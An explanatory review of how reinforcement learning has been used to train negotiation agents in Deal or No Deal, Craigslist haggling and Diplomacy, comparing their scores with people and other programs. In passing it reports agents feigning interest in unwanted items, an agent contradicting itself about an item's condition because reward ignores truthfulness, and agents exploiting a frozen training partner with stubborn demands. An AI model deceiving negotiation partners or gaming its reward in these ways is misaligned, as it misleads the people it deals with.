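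All six agents had learned from reward, and the imitation model wasn't tested with people in this study, so the results don't show whether any of the agents improved on imitation. They do show that an absolute score means little outside its own experiment. The 2017 recipe earned 4.3 points with people in 2017, with a 67 percent agreement rate, and 5.58 points in 2023, with an 80 percent agreement rate. That gap is larger than any gap between two systems in either table of human results. The 2023 participants came from a different website, took part once each, and could win a bonus that depended partly on their performance.

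### Language models that practise against themselves

Liao and colleagues started with GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model that already wrote good English, and gave it only the rules. Two copies played 500 games against each other. The team trained the model on the dialogues that scored above average and repeated the process up to ten times. This is a crude way to learn from reward, since the model only imitates its own better games, but it required no human dialogues.

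The models played 1,175 games with people, at different stages of training and in two versions of the game. In the original version, where each player wants only their own points, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when the model played itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 when it played people. The agreement rate with people rose from 13.3 to 76.5 percent.

The score rose mainly because the model reached agreement more often. Dividing each score by its agreement rate gives about 6.0 points per deal for a score of 0.8 at 13.3 percent agreement, and about 6.4 for 4.9 at 76.5 percent, which is hardly a change given the rounding in the first pair. Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion from games with people, where the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 over all games and −0.04 over games that ended in a deal. The model had learned to follow the rules, keep track of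 the objects and enter a split that matched the conversation, but it had not learned to bargain better. About half of its games with people still ended without a Pareto-optimal deal.

The 4.9 points and 76.5 percent agreement are almost exactly what the small imitation model achieved with people in 2017 (4.7 points and 76.5 percent). The pay and the participants were different, so the match doesn't show how the two compare in skill. It is still a reason not to read too much into the sixfold improvement, which is so large mostly because the starting point was near zero.

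A second experiment comes closer to testing the 2017 claim. Liao and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5 on 300 human dialogues from the 2017 records, and it then scored 4.8 points with people. After successive rounds of self-play, it scored 5.3, 5.7 and 5.5. This is the best evidence in these studies, though modest, that learning from reward adds something to imitation when the partner is human. In a parallel run that began with dialogues written by GPT-4, the score went from 4.2 to 4.7 to 5.8 and then dropped to 3.6, so scores can swing by a point or two between rounds. The 300 dialogues also excluded games that scored zero, so the "imitation" model had already learned from data selected by reward.

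Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 check messages for false statements about the player's values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted the conversation. The share of messages with these problems fell from 27 to 6 percent after self-play, which they contrast with the deception in the 2017 paper. The two findings are compatible. Asking for books you don't want is not a false statement about their value, so this check would probably have missed feigned interest.

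The experiments also varied the players' objectives. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two players' points, the first player's reward was $X + \lambda Y$, with $\lambda = 0$ for the original game, 1 for full cooperation and −1 for strict competition. Cooperative training raised scores with people from 4.6 to 11.6 out of a possible 19. Under competitive training, the model began to enter the other player's share instead of its own. Two copies that both do this still produce matching entries, so the agreement rate in self-play rose, but with people the model failed to agree in about 95 percent of early test games.

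### Newer models and unfamiliar partners

Three recent studies train open language models on this game by reinforcement learning. All report large gains, but none included human players.

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from logged conversations. They fitted a second model to predict how well a conversation would end after a given message, then used its predictions as the reward. Their score divides the agent's points by 5 and multiplies the result by 0.9 for each turn after the first, so it favours quick deals. On held-out scenarios, the untrained model scored 0.52, a version trained to imitate its own successful conversations scored 0.50, and the reward-trained version scored 0.70. They trained each method three times from different random starts, and the standard error for the reward-trained version was 0.01,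 so luck in training is unlikely to explain its gain, a possibility the 2017 paper left open. However, the partner was the same untrained model in both training and testing.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.665 of the far larger GPT-5.5. Their margin of ±0.008 comes from repeated tests of one trained model.

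Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, followed the 2017 recipe by training a 9-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of its starting point. They then had it negotiate with itself and with two stronger language models not used in its training, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They compared it with a pair of models that trained together, each on its own reward, and sometimes faced older versions of each other. The points below are the agreement rate times the agent's share of the points in agreed deals, scaled to the game's 10 points. The joint figures are for one of the two models trained together.

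| Partner in the test | Frozen partner: agreement | Frozen partner: points | Joint training: agreement | Joint training: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its training partner | 89.7% | 6.8 | 97.4% | 5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.4% | 2.9 | 94.8% | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.6% | 1.9 | 98.4% | 5.7 |
| A copy of itself | 56.3% | 3.4 | 71.9% | 5.0 |

The agent trained against a frozen copy has both the highest score in the table, 6.8, and the lowest, 1.9. If it had been tested only against its training partner, it would have looked better than the jointly trained model. The 2017 results showed the same pattern, with people as the opponents instead of stronger language models. The problem is worse here because the agent reached fewer deals and also scored fewer points in the deals it made.

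Joint training worked much better with unfamiliar partners, but it did not remove the problem entirely. The two models agreed with each other 97.4 percent of the time but with copies of themselves only about 71 percent, so each had adapted partly to its particular partner. The choice of frozen partner also matters a good deal. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter model against a frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, it agreed with the unfamiliar GLM-5.2 in 88.4 percent of negotiations and earned about 5.2 points, closing most of the gap to the jointly trained model's 5.6.

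## Haggling over Craigslist listings: learned policies and a hand-written price rule

The Deal or No Deal agents learned what to ask for and how to word it at the same time, from the same reward. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used separate programs for the two tasks and had their agents haggle over second-hand goods. In negotiations with people, their reinforcement learning agent got its full target price whenever it closed a deal, but it closed only 22 percent of the time. A program that split the difference by a hand-written rule got much less per deal but closed 75 percent. Which one bargains better depends on how bad it is to end without a deal.

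### Buying a used television

He and colleagues took 1,402 real advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from Craigslist, a classified-ads website. Each advertisement gave three scenarios, with the buyer's target price at 50, 70 or 90 percent of the listing price. Both sides see the listing price, but only the buyer sees the target. Mechanical Turk workers produced 6,682 dialogues with each other, with about twice as many words per turn as in Deal or No Deal. Either side can enter a final offer, which the other accepts or rejects, and either can quit.

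In one dialogue, the seller listed a ten-year-old television at $275 and the buyer's target was $192. The buyer opened at $150, the seller countered at $245 with free delivery, and they settled on $225, including delivery.

The study scores a deal by its distance from the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target:

$$u_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{m - p}{h}, \qquad u_{\text{seller}} = -u_{\text{buyer}}$$

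Here $p$ is the final price, $m$ the midpoint and $h$ half the distance between the two prices. For the television, $m$ is $233.50 and $h$ is $41.50, so the buyer's utility was 8.50/41.50, or about 0.2, and the seller's about −0.2. The buyer's utility would be 1 at $192 and −1 at the full price of $275. The free delivery doesn't affect either utility, although it may have closed the deal.

### Moves such as propose(150)

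The parser, a small set of rules, turns each incoming message into a coarse move. It looks for prices and phrases such as "go lower", so "How about 150?" becomes propose(150). It ignores most of what people write, including personal hardships and offers of free extras.

The manager, which is the agent's policy, reads the sequence of coarse moves so far and picks the next one, for example counter(245). It chooses from fewer than ten kinds of move and represents prices as positions on a scale between the agent's bottom line and its target.

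The generator then searches the human dialogues for messages that made the same kind of move in a similar context, picks one, and replaces its price with the new one (as in "How about [price]?"). Because people wrote every sentence it can send, training on reward can't make its grammar worse.

He and colleagues built the manager in three ways. A supervised manager imitates the moves in the human records. A reinforcement learning manager starts as a copy of the supervised one and is trained for 5,000 dialogues against a frozen supervised partner, with one of three rewards: its own utility, the equality of the two sides' utilities, or the length of the conversation. A negotiation without a deal earns −1 under all three rewards.

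In the third version, a hybrid, a learned model picks the kind of move and a rule sets the price. For a counteroffer, the price is halfway between the two sides' current proposals. The hybrid rejects any final offer worse than its bottom line, which for a seller is 70 percent of the listing price, and accepts any other. If it were asking $275 for the television and the buyer had offered $150, it would counter at $212.50, whereas the human seller said $245.

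A buyer who knew the rule could beat it easily, because each counteroffer closes half the remaining gap whether or not the other side has moved. If the buyer kept repeating $200, the counteroffers would fall to $237.50, then $218.75, then $209.38. But the people in the test had no reason to expect this rule.

For comparison, the team also trained supervised and reinforcement learning agents that wrote their messages word by word, with no coarse moves in between.

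### Tests with people

Workers chatted with one of the nine systems or with another worker, then rated their partner from 1 to 5 for reasonable human behaviour. The first three columns of numbers below come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them, as explained in the next part.

| Agent | Human-likeness | Agreement rate | Utility | Per dialogue, failure worth 0 | Per dialogue, failure worth −1 |
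|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Supervised, words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Supervised, moves | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| RL for utility, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| RL for utility, moves | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | 0.22 | −0.56 |
| RL for length, moves | 3.0 | 40% | 0.89 | 0.36 | −0.24 |

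The word-level supervised agent gave in too easily. In one negotiation over a fitness tracker listed at $60, it offered $52, then agreed immediately when the seller asked for the full price with delivery. The supervised agent that chose negotiation moves instead of words got better prices and closed more deals. The hybrid agent got even better prices but closed fewer deals than the move-based agent.

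The agent trained to choose moves that maximize utility learned to name a price and stick to it. He et al. attribute this to its partner, which was frozen during training and "often agrees after a few turns of insistence", as the partner in Deal or No Deal did.

### What a failed deal costs

He and colleagues don't say whether their average utilities include failed negotiations, but the averages must cover agreed deals only. A stubborn agent that gets its target price scores exactly 1 on the deal. With an agreement rate of 22 percent, its average would be about 0.22 if failures counted as 0, and about −0.56 if they counted as −1. The published figure is 1.00, both for this agent and for the word-level one, which closed 31 percent of its negotiations.

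That makes it possible to work out an average over all dialogues for any cost of failure. If $a$ is the agreement rate, $u$ the utility per deal and $c$ the cost of a failure, then

$$V(c) = a\,u - (1-a)\,c$$

With $c = 0$, the utility-trained agent over moves scores $0.22 \times 1.00 = 0.22$ per dialogue and the hybrid scores $0.75 \times 0.23 = 0.17$, so reinforcement learning is slightly ahead. With $c = 1$, the penalty used in training, the scores are −0.56 and −0.08, and the hybrid is far ahead. The scores are equal at $c \approx 0.09$, the solution of $0.22 - 0.78c = 0.1725 - 0.25c$.

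The penalty a buyer assigns to a failed negotiation corresponds to the highest price that buyer would pay. For the television, scoring a failure as 0 implies a limit of $233.50, because a deal at that price also scores 0. A penalty of 1 implies a limit of the full $275, and the break-even penalty of 0.09 implies a limit of about $237. A buyer willing to pay more than $237 does better with the hybrid, and a buyer with a lower limit does better with the stubborn agent. For a buyer whose limit is $275, the hybrid is worth about $38 per negotiation and the stubborn agent about $18.

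So the winner depends on a number the experimenter picks, but some choices are easier to defend than others. He and colleagues set the buyer's bottom line at the listing price and trained with a penalty of 1, which are consistent choices. By that standard, the hybrid clearly won and reinforcement learning did harm. Measured by the reward used in its reinforcement learning, the manager started from a supervised agent that earned −0.11 per dialogue with people and finished at −0.56. The word-level agent improved from −0.49 to −0.38, but its rating for human-likeness fell from 3.0 to 1.7.

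The stubborn agent's 0.05 lead at zero cost is also too small to rely on. The study does not report the number of chats per system, but with 100 each, the standard error of a 22 percent agreement rate would be about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the lead. The 53-point gap between the two agreement rates, however, is unlikely to be due to chance.

The −0.07 for people can only describe one role, buyer or seller, because one side's gain is the other's loss and two people's scores must average 0. If a failed dialogue scores −1, people average −0.09 per dialogue across both roles, about the same as the hybrid.

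The agent rewarded only for keeping the conversation going had the odder result. It learned to ask questions and put off making a final offer. It beat the utility-trained agent that chose among moves, whatever the penalty for failure, because it closed more deals and earned nearly as much on each. It even beat the hybrid until the penalty reached about 0.52. Presumably people are more willing to deal with a partner who asks about the item first.

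The study's fairness column has a similar problem to its utility column. In every Craigslist row, the fairness score is exactly −2 times the absolute value of the average utility. An agent that badly overpaid in half its deals and underpaid by as much in the rest would get a perfect score, so the column shows whether an agent leans to one side on average, not how fair its individual deals were.

### Three sentences repeated

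Training reduced the word-level agents to repeating a few sentences. The utility-trained agent's three most common sentences made up 81.6 percent of its output, and for the agents trained for fairness and for length the figure was 100 percent. The utility-trained agent almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. This was enough against the frozen partner, so the reward did not discourage it.

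The three reinforcement learning agents that learned over coarse moves scored 2.8 to 3.0 for human-likeness, against 1.7 to 1.9 for the word-level ones. He et al. conclude that learning over moves avoids degenerate behaviour. This is true of the language, and the design almost guarantees it, because the generator only sends sentences that people wrote. But the utility-trained agent over moves still learned a degenerate strategy. It insisted on its price just as the word-level agent did, and closed fewer deals.

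### Deal or No Deal again

The team also ran its systems on Deal or No Deal, using the 2017 code to train the word-level agents. To compare the methods fairly, it left out both the supervised updates during training and the rollouts.

The agreement rate with people fell to 33 percent, from 67 percent for the original reinforcement learning agent. The agent often repeated the same demand word for word. It averaged 2.9 points and its partners 1.8. The supervised word-level agent scored 4.7, as it did in 2017, so different participants or pay are unlikely to explain the drop. Neither agreement rate includes rollouts, so the likelier cause is the missing supervised updates. Training on the human records every few steps seems to have given the 2017 agent much of its ability to negotiate with people.

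These scores evidently count failed negotiations as zero. If 2.9 and 1.8 were averages over closed deals only, the two sides together would have collected 4.7 points per deal, compared with about 14 for people and agents in 2017. Dividing by the agreement rate gives the agent a more believable 8.8 points per deal. The table therefore uses two conventions. The stubborn agent gets the best possible score on Craigslist, where the utilities leave out failures, but the same behaviour scores close to the bottom on Deal or No Deal, where failures are included.

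Here too, agents earned the most points when trained on a reward other than their own points. A word-level agent trained to make the two sides' scores equal earned 5.7 points, with 79 percent agreement, compared with 2.9 points for the utility-trained agent. People playing each other earned about 5.4. The agent trained for equal scores tended to repeat itself, but this did no harm because most of its offers were reasonable and its partners accepted them immediately.

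The hybrid's rules for this game are more elaborate. It estimates what the partner values, gives up the item it values least compared with how much the partner values it, and takes something the partner seems not to want. The hybrid and its partners each scored 5.2 points, with 72 percent agreement. Its human-likeness score of 4.2 was the highest of any program in either game.

### Partners of several kinds

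Later work on the Craigslist data has mostly addressed the problem of the frozen partner. In *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020) built seven kinds of opponent, from one that holds its price to the end to one that concedes steadily from the midpoint. Their agent guesses which kind it is facing, predicts how that kind would answer each possible move, and combines the prediction with a policy already learned from reward. After six of the opponent's turns, its guess was right about 69 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent by chance.

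Over the mixed population, the agent reached agreement in 56 percent of its negotiations, compared with 47 percent for plain reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues report this difference of 9 percentage points as a "20% higher" agreement rate, which is a relative gain. The gain varied a good deal with the partner, with agreement rising from 57 to 88 percent with the steady conceder and from 42 to 44 percent with a competitive opponent.

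Their supervised agent with rules closed fewer than 1 percent of its deals, but this is weak evidence against the hybrid approach because the agent is a different program from the original hybrid. It accepts only deals that reach 70 percent of its target, and it bargained against variants of itself that were also inflexible. The agent trained on labels for seven opponent types was tested on those same types, so its result shows that it can tell familiar types apart, but not how it would treat a new one.

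Yang and colleagues score a failure as 0, the same score a side gets for paying or accepting the other's target price. Such a deal scores −1 on the 2018 scale, so a 0 is a much worse result on their scale than on the 2018 one.

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, trained a seller agent only on the recorded human dialogues, without a simulated partner. This method is called offline reinforcement learning. GPT-2, a language model, generates five replies, the program draws five prices, and a learned value function scores the 25 combinations. The researchers then tested this agent and the 2018 agents against five buyer programs, with 200 negotiations per pairing. Revenue is the sale price as a fraction of the listing price, or 0 if the sale fails.

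| Buyer program | Utility-trained seller of 2018: deals | Revenue | Best offline seller: deals | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the difference | 1% | 0.01 | 74% | 0.51 |
| Concedes a quarter of the difference | 0% | 0.00 | 77.5% | 0.49 |
| RL for utility | 11% | 0.07 | 98% | 0.70 |
| RL for fairness | 100% | 1.00 | 99.5% | 0.87 |
| RL for length | 100% | 1.00 | 94.5% | 0.79 |
| Average | 42.4% | 0.42 | 88.7% | 0.67 |

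The stubborn seller got either the whole listing price or next to nothing, depending on the buyer. Its average of 0.42 therefore depends heavily on which five buyers Verma and colleagues chose. Adding two more buyers that paid the full price would have raised it to 0.58. The agent trained for length did well again, with an average revenue of 0.66, statistically indistinguishable from the offline agent's 0.67, although the offline agent closed significantly more deals.

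Counting an unsold item as zero revenue treats it as worthless to the seller. For the television, that gives a utility of about −5.6 on the 2018 scale, a far harsher penalty for failure than He and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues made the same choice in 2025 when they trained a seller on this data. The reward was the sale price divided by the listing price, or 0 if there was no agreement.

Verma and colleagues also varied the penalty for a rejection in training, and the agent's results depended on their choice. With no penalty, the agent kept asking for nearly the full price, closed 34 percent of 50 negotiations with a rule-based buyer, and earned 0.29. With the penalty they settled on, it closed 66 percent and earned 0.51. A larger penalty raised these figures to 90 percent and 0.68. The middle penalty was already severe, since it gave a rejection the same reward as giving the item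 away and also paying the buyer twice its listing price.

Sixteen volunteers rated a version of the offline agent 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the 2018 utility-trained agent 2.1. The offline agent wrote fluently, but in one chat it said that an item had a small scratch and, a few messages later, that it had none. Verma and colleagues point out that the reward does not depend on whether the agent tells the truth.

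Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, trained a buyer against 40 simulated sellers with different personalities and ways of resisting. A small trained network chooses the strategy for each turn, and a language model writes the message. In tests against 300 simulated sellers, the buyer reached a deal 69 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the same system trained against one fixed partner. Its share of the price range, counting failures as 0, was 0.41, compared with 0.35.

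The system trained on varied partners scored higher entirely because it closed more deals. Dividing each system's price share by its deal rate gives 0.59 of the range per deal for that system and 0.61 for the one trained on a single partner. Training on ten personalities gave a deal rate of 67 percent, which was most of the improvement in deals, but almost none of the improvement in price share. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also found that an older planner trained against a single simulator got worse at price negotiation after about 600 practice dialogues, as one would expect if it was learning that simulator's habits. Their test sellers were new individuals from the same 20 personality categories as the training sellers. In trials with people, the new agent also did better than the older planner.

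By 2026, testing against varied simulated partners had become common practice on this data, according to *METRO* (2026). Reporting has also improved. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) gives the deal rate next to the price score, so readers can choose their own penalty for failed negotiations.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, trained the agent and its partner in turn, rewarding the partner for resisting, provided that a judge found its replies rational. Against deliberately difficult simulated partners on the Craigslist task, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 62 percent of dialogues, compared with 56 percent for a supervised version of the model and 32 percent for a version that only added a strategy planner. Against easier partners the figures were 69, 65 and 43 percent, so the lead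 over the supervised version grew from 4 points to 6 when the partners became harder.

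## Diplomacy: results that depend on who the other players are

The Craigslist agents did better after training with varied partners, though each faced only one partner at a time. Diplomacy is a board game for seven players in which nobody can win without allies and agreements are not binding. An agent can score well among one set of players and badly among another, equally skilled set.

### Allies without contracts

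Each player runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Everyone starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright, and otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw. The game uses no dice, and all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together.

All units are equally strong, so an attack needs support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy while Germany orders one there from Munich. Neither army gets in. If France's army in Marseille supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Italy can still stop it by attacking Marseille, which cancels the support. A unit can also support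 another player's unit, and much of the bargaining is about this kind of support.

In the full game, players talk privately in pairs before each turn and may promise one thing and order another. Most early research used the "no-press" version, which has no messages, so players can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's attack.

Researchers usually score a drawn game by the sum of squares. If player $i$ holds $C_i$ centres, the score is

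$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

If four survivors hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the leader scores $144/324$, or 44 percent, and the last scores 5 percent. An outright winner scores 100 percent. The seven players' scores always add up to 100 percent, so the average is 14.3 percent. Several papers call this score a win rate, but a player can score above zero without winning a single game.

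### Why self-play promises less with seven players

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can in principle learn everything it needs by playing against itself. With a suitable algorithm and enough computation, it reaches a policy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average against any opponent. The opponent gains nothing by departing from its own best policy.

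With seven players this protection disappears, because two opponents can both gain at the expense of a third player. If six players agreed to attack the seventh, no policy could save that player.

Coordination causes a further problem. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province. They can capture it if either unit moves in while the other supports it. The attack fails if both move, because they block each other, or if both support. One group of players might settle on "north moves" and another on "south moves". Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to depart from it.

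If one player from the first group plays with six from the second, it has no partner who shares its habit, while each of the others has five. It will do badly, and so will a lone player from the second group among six from the first, even though the two habits are equally good.

### Imitation, rules and reward without messages

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a supervised agent, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. They then trained a copy of it with reinforcement learning, using about a million steps of self-play. To test the agents, they had one agent play a single power against six copies of another agent, much like the one-against-three tests in Catan.

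| Single agent | Six opponents | Games | Won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised DipNet | Random | 1,000 | 100.0% |
| Supervised DipNet | DumbBot (rule-based) | 950 | 74.8% |
| Supervised DipNet | Albert (rule-based) | 208 | 28.9% |
| Albert | Supervised DipNet | 278 | 5.8% |
| RL DipNet | Supervised DipNet | 1,000 | 14.0% |
| Supervised DipNet | RL DipNet | 1,000 | 6.2% |

Many games end without an outright winner, so seven equal players would each win less than 14.3 percent of games. The supervised agent, trained by imitation, clearly beat Albert, the best rule-based program of the time, both when one supervised agent played six copies of Albert and when the numbers were reversed. The reinforcement learning agent did somewhat better than the supervised agent in the last two rows. But in a separate tournament with mixed tables, the supervised agent's rating was slightly, though not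 significantly, higher (28.1 against 27.4). Anthony and colleagues repeated the training with a better network and also found no significant improvement.

Learning from reward also made the agent worse at cooperating. Paquette and colleagues measured how often one power's support for another power's unit determined whether that unit succeeded. This was true of 10.2 percent of such supports among copies of the supervised agent and 5.3 percent among copies of the reinforcement learning agent, although the reinforcement learning agent offered them more often. For people, the figure was 7.7 percent without messages and 23.6 percent with private messages, which suggests how much talking can help players cooperate.

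The next large gain came from planning. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which adds search to a supervised policy. Each turn, the supervised policy proposes likely orders for all seven players. SearchBot then simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times, shifting each player towards orders that would have done better, and plays the resulting orders for its own side. One SearchBot among six supervised DipNets scored 51.1 percent, and one DipNet among six SearchBots scored 0.7 percent. Against six Alberts, SearchBot scored 69.3 percent, though in only 25 games.

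Gray and colleagues also tested a variant that assumed the other players would follow the supervised policy and chose the best reply to that. Among six copies of the supervised policy, the variant scored 69.3 percent and SearchBot 52.7 percent. But the variant scored 11.1 percent among six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2 percent among six copies of the variant. Ranking the two by their scores against the weaker supervised policy would therefore have wrongly predicted which did better when they played each other.

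SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy. It averaged 26.6 percent, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Two human players who had finished first and second at a 2017 championship also tried to find weaknesses in the programs by playing repeatedly against six copies of the same one. Over 35 games each, they averaged 39.1 percent against DipNet, 22.5 percent against SearchBot's supervised policy and 5.7 percent against SearchBot.

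Training an opponent to exploit SearchBot was too slow, so the researchers trained one against a faster network that imitated it. This opponent scored at least 42 percent. The researchers expected SearchBot itself to be harder to exploit, but the experts' failure to find a weakness in 35 games does not prove it had none.

### One among six, in both directions

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, that started with random networks and learned only by playing itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France versus Austria, it scored 87 percent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

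Even there, where self-play has a theoretical guarantee, an opponent trained solely to beat DORA won 90.5 percent of the games. The guarantee holds only if self-play reaches the exact solution, and a neural network approximates that solution.

The seven-player results were quite different. The table gives sum-of-squares scores for each pair of agents, first with one copy of A against six of B, then with one of B against six of A. The "human-initialised agent" used much the same training method but started from networks already trained on human games.

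| A | B | One A among six B | One B among six A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | Supervised DipNet | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DORA | Supervised DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | Human-initialised agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

In the top three rows, A scores more than an even share when it is alone, and B scores less. Both tests favour A, so it is reasonable to call A the stronger agent, at least in games between these two.

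In the bottom three rows, the lone agent scores below an even share. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0 percent, leaving an average of 14.8 percent for each SearchBot. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 percent, leaving an average of 16.5 percent for each DORA. Which of the two looks better therefore depends on which one is alone.

Which result matters more depends on the opponents the agent will face, so DORA's smaller loss does not settle the comparison. SearchBot's supervised policy learned from human games, so six SearchBots are a closer stand-in for six people than six DORAs are. For an agent meant to play with people, the 11.0 percent is the relevant figure.

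In a two-player zero-sum game, no other players affect the result. If one agent scores 60 percent against another, the second scores 40 percent, so one match-up shows which of the two does better against the other.

The clearest example is the last row, where two agents trained with the same method from different random starts each did badly among copies of the other. These training runs apparently produced different habits, whereas in the earlier examples of variation between runs, some runs produced stronger agents than others.

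Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman play in Diplomacy, a seven-player game. They contrast it with multiplayer poker, where self-play had succeeded but players have far fewer chances to cooperate.

### Keeping the learned policy close to human play

One remedy is to let an agent seek reward but charge it for playing unlike a person, an approach known as human-regularised training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay* introduced the underlying search method, piKL, in 2021. A player in this method maximises

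$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected score when player $i$ follows policy $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. The supervised policy $\tau_i$ imitates people. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the player puts more weight on orders that people rarely choose. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing from human play. After many rounds of search, the probability of an order $a$ with expected score $Q(a)$ approaches

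$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose order A 90 percent of the time and order B 10 percent of the time, and the expected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the player picks B 23 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it picks B more than 99.9 percent of the time. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the player imitate people less and rely more on the scores it calculates.

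A moderate penalty for departing from human-like play improved both the agent's results and its realism. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), search with $\lambda = 0.001$ scored about 5 percent higher than search without the penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. An agent will plan better around human players if it predicts their moves more accurately.

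*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built this search into self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have different values of $\lambda$, from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly try to score points. After the opening turn, it chooses its own orders with the lowest value, so it can depart from human habits while still expecting fairly human play from others.

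The researchers made two versions, which differ in the penalties used during training. They first tested them in games where all seven players were programs drawn at random from a mixed population. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. One of the comparison agents, BRBot, had learned the best response to an agent that only imitates human play.

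| Agent | Score among mixed programs | Score among people (50 games) | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover players with at least five games, and the ± figures are standard errors. DORA was superhuman in the two-player game but only an ordinary player here. Its 14-point deficit to Diplodocus-High is almost three standard errors. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than one standard error of the difference. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point and add that the results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players.

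The mixed population allows a cleaner comparison with imitation. HedgeBot, which combines search with a supervised policy and uses the same network design as Diplodocus, scored 14 percent. The two Diplodocus agents scored about twice that, which is good evidence that learning from reward helped once the researchers kept it close to human play.

SearchBot's record shows that comparing scores between populations can be misleading. In 2020 it scored 26.6 percent among people on webDiplomacy, almost the same as Diplodocus in the 2022 tournament. In the 2022 population of programs, SearchBot scored 7 percent and Diplodocus 28 or 29 percent. The two scores against people came from different players under different conditions, so their similarity does not indicate similar strength.

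### How Cicero plans and writes

Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, plays the full game with private messages in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it connects a planner like Diplodocus's to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which was further trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games.

Cicero's planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of planned orders for Cicero and the player it is writing to, and the language model turns it into a message. If the intent has Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austria's support, the language model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" An earlier Craigslist haggling system by He and colleagues separated planning from wording in a similar way, with far simpler moves.

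The human messages weren't labeled with intents, so the researchers had to infer them. They trained a separate model to predict the orders two players would give, based on their conversation up to a given message. They trained it only on cases where the players seemed to be telling the truth. They then labeled each human message with this model's predictions and trained the language model to write the message from its label.

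During a turn, Cicero works through the following steps:

1. A supervised model predicts each player's orders from the board and their conversation with Cicero.
2. The planner adjusts the predictions with the penalty method above, so that a player who has promised something but would gain a lot by breaking the promise becomes less predictable.
3. Cicero picks its own orders as a good reply to the predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what its own messages suggest.
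4. For the player it is writing to, it picks the orders most useful to itself among those that the player might plausibly accept.
5. The language model writes a message to fit both sets of orders, and filters discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

Cicero updates its plan each time it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England, which it is fighting. If England agrees and offers to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85 percent chance that England will do so, and pulls back its own fleet. If England refuses, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences. If England also asks it to abandon two provinces, the planner rejects that request because it would leave Cicero too exposed.

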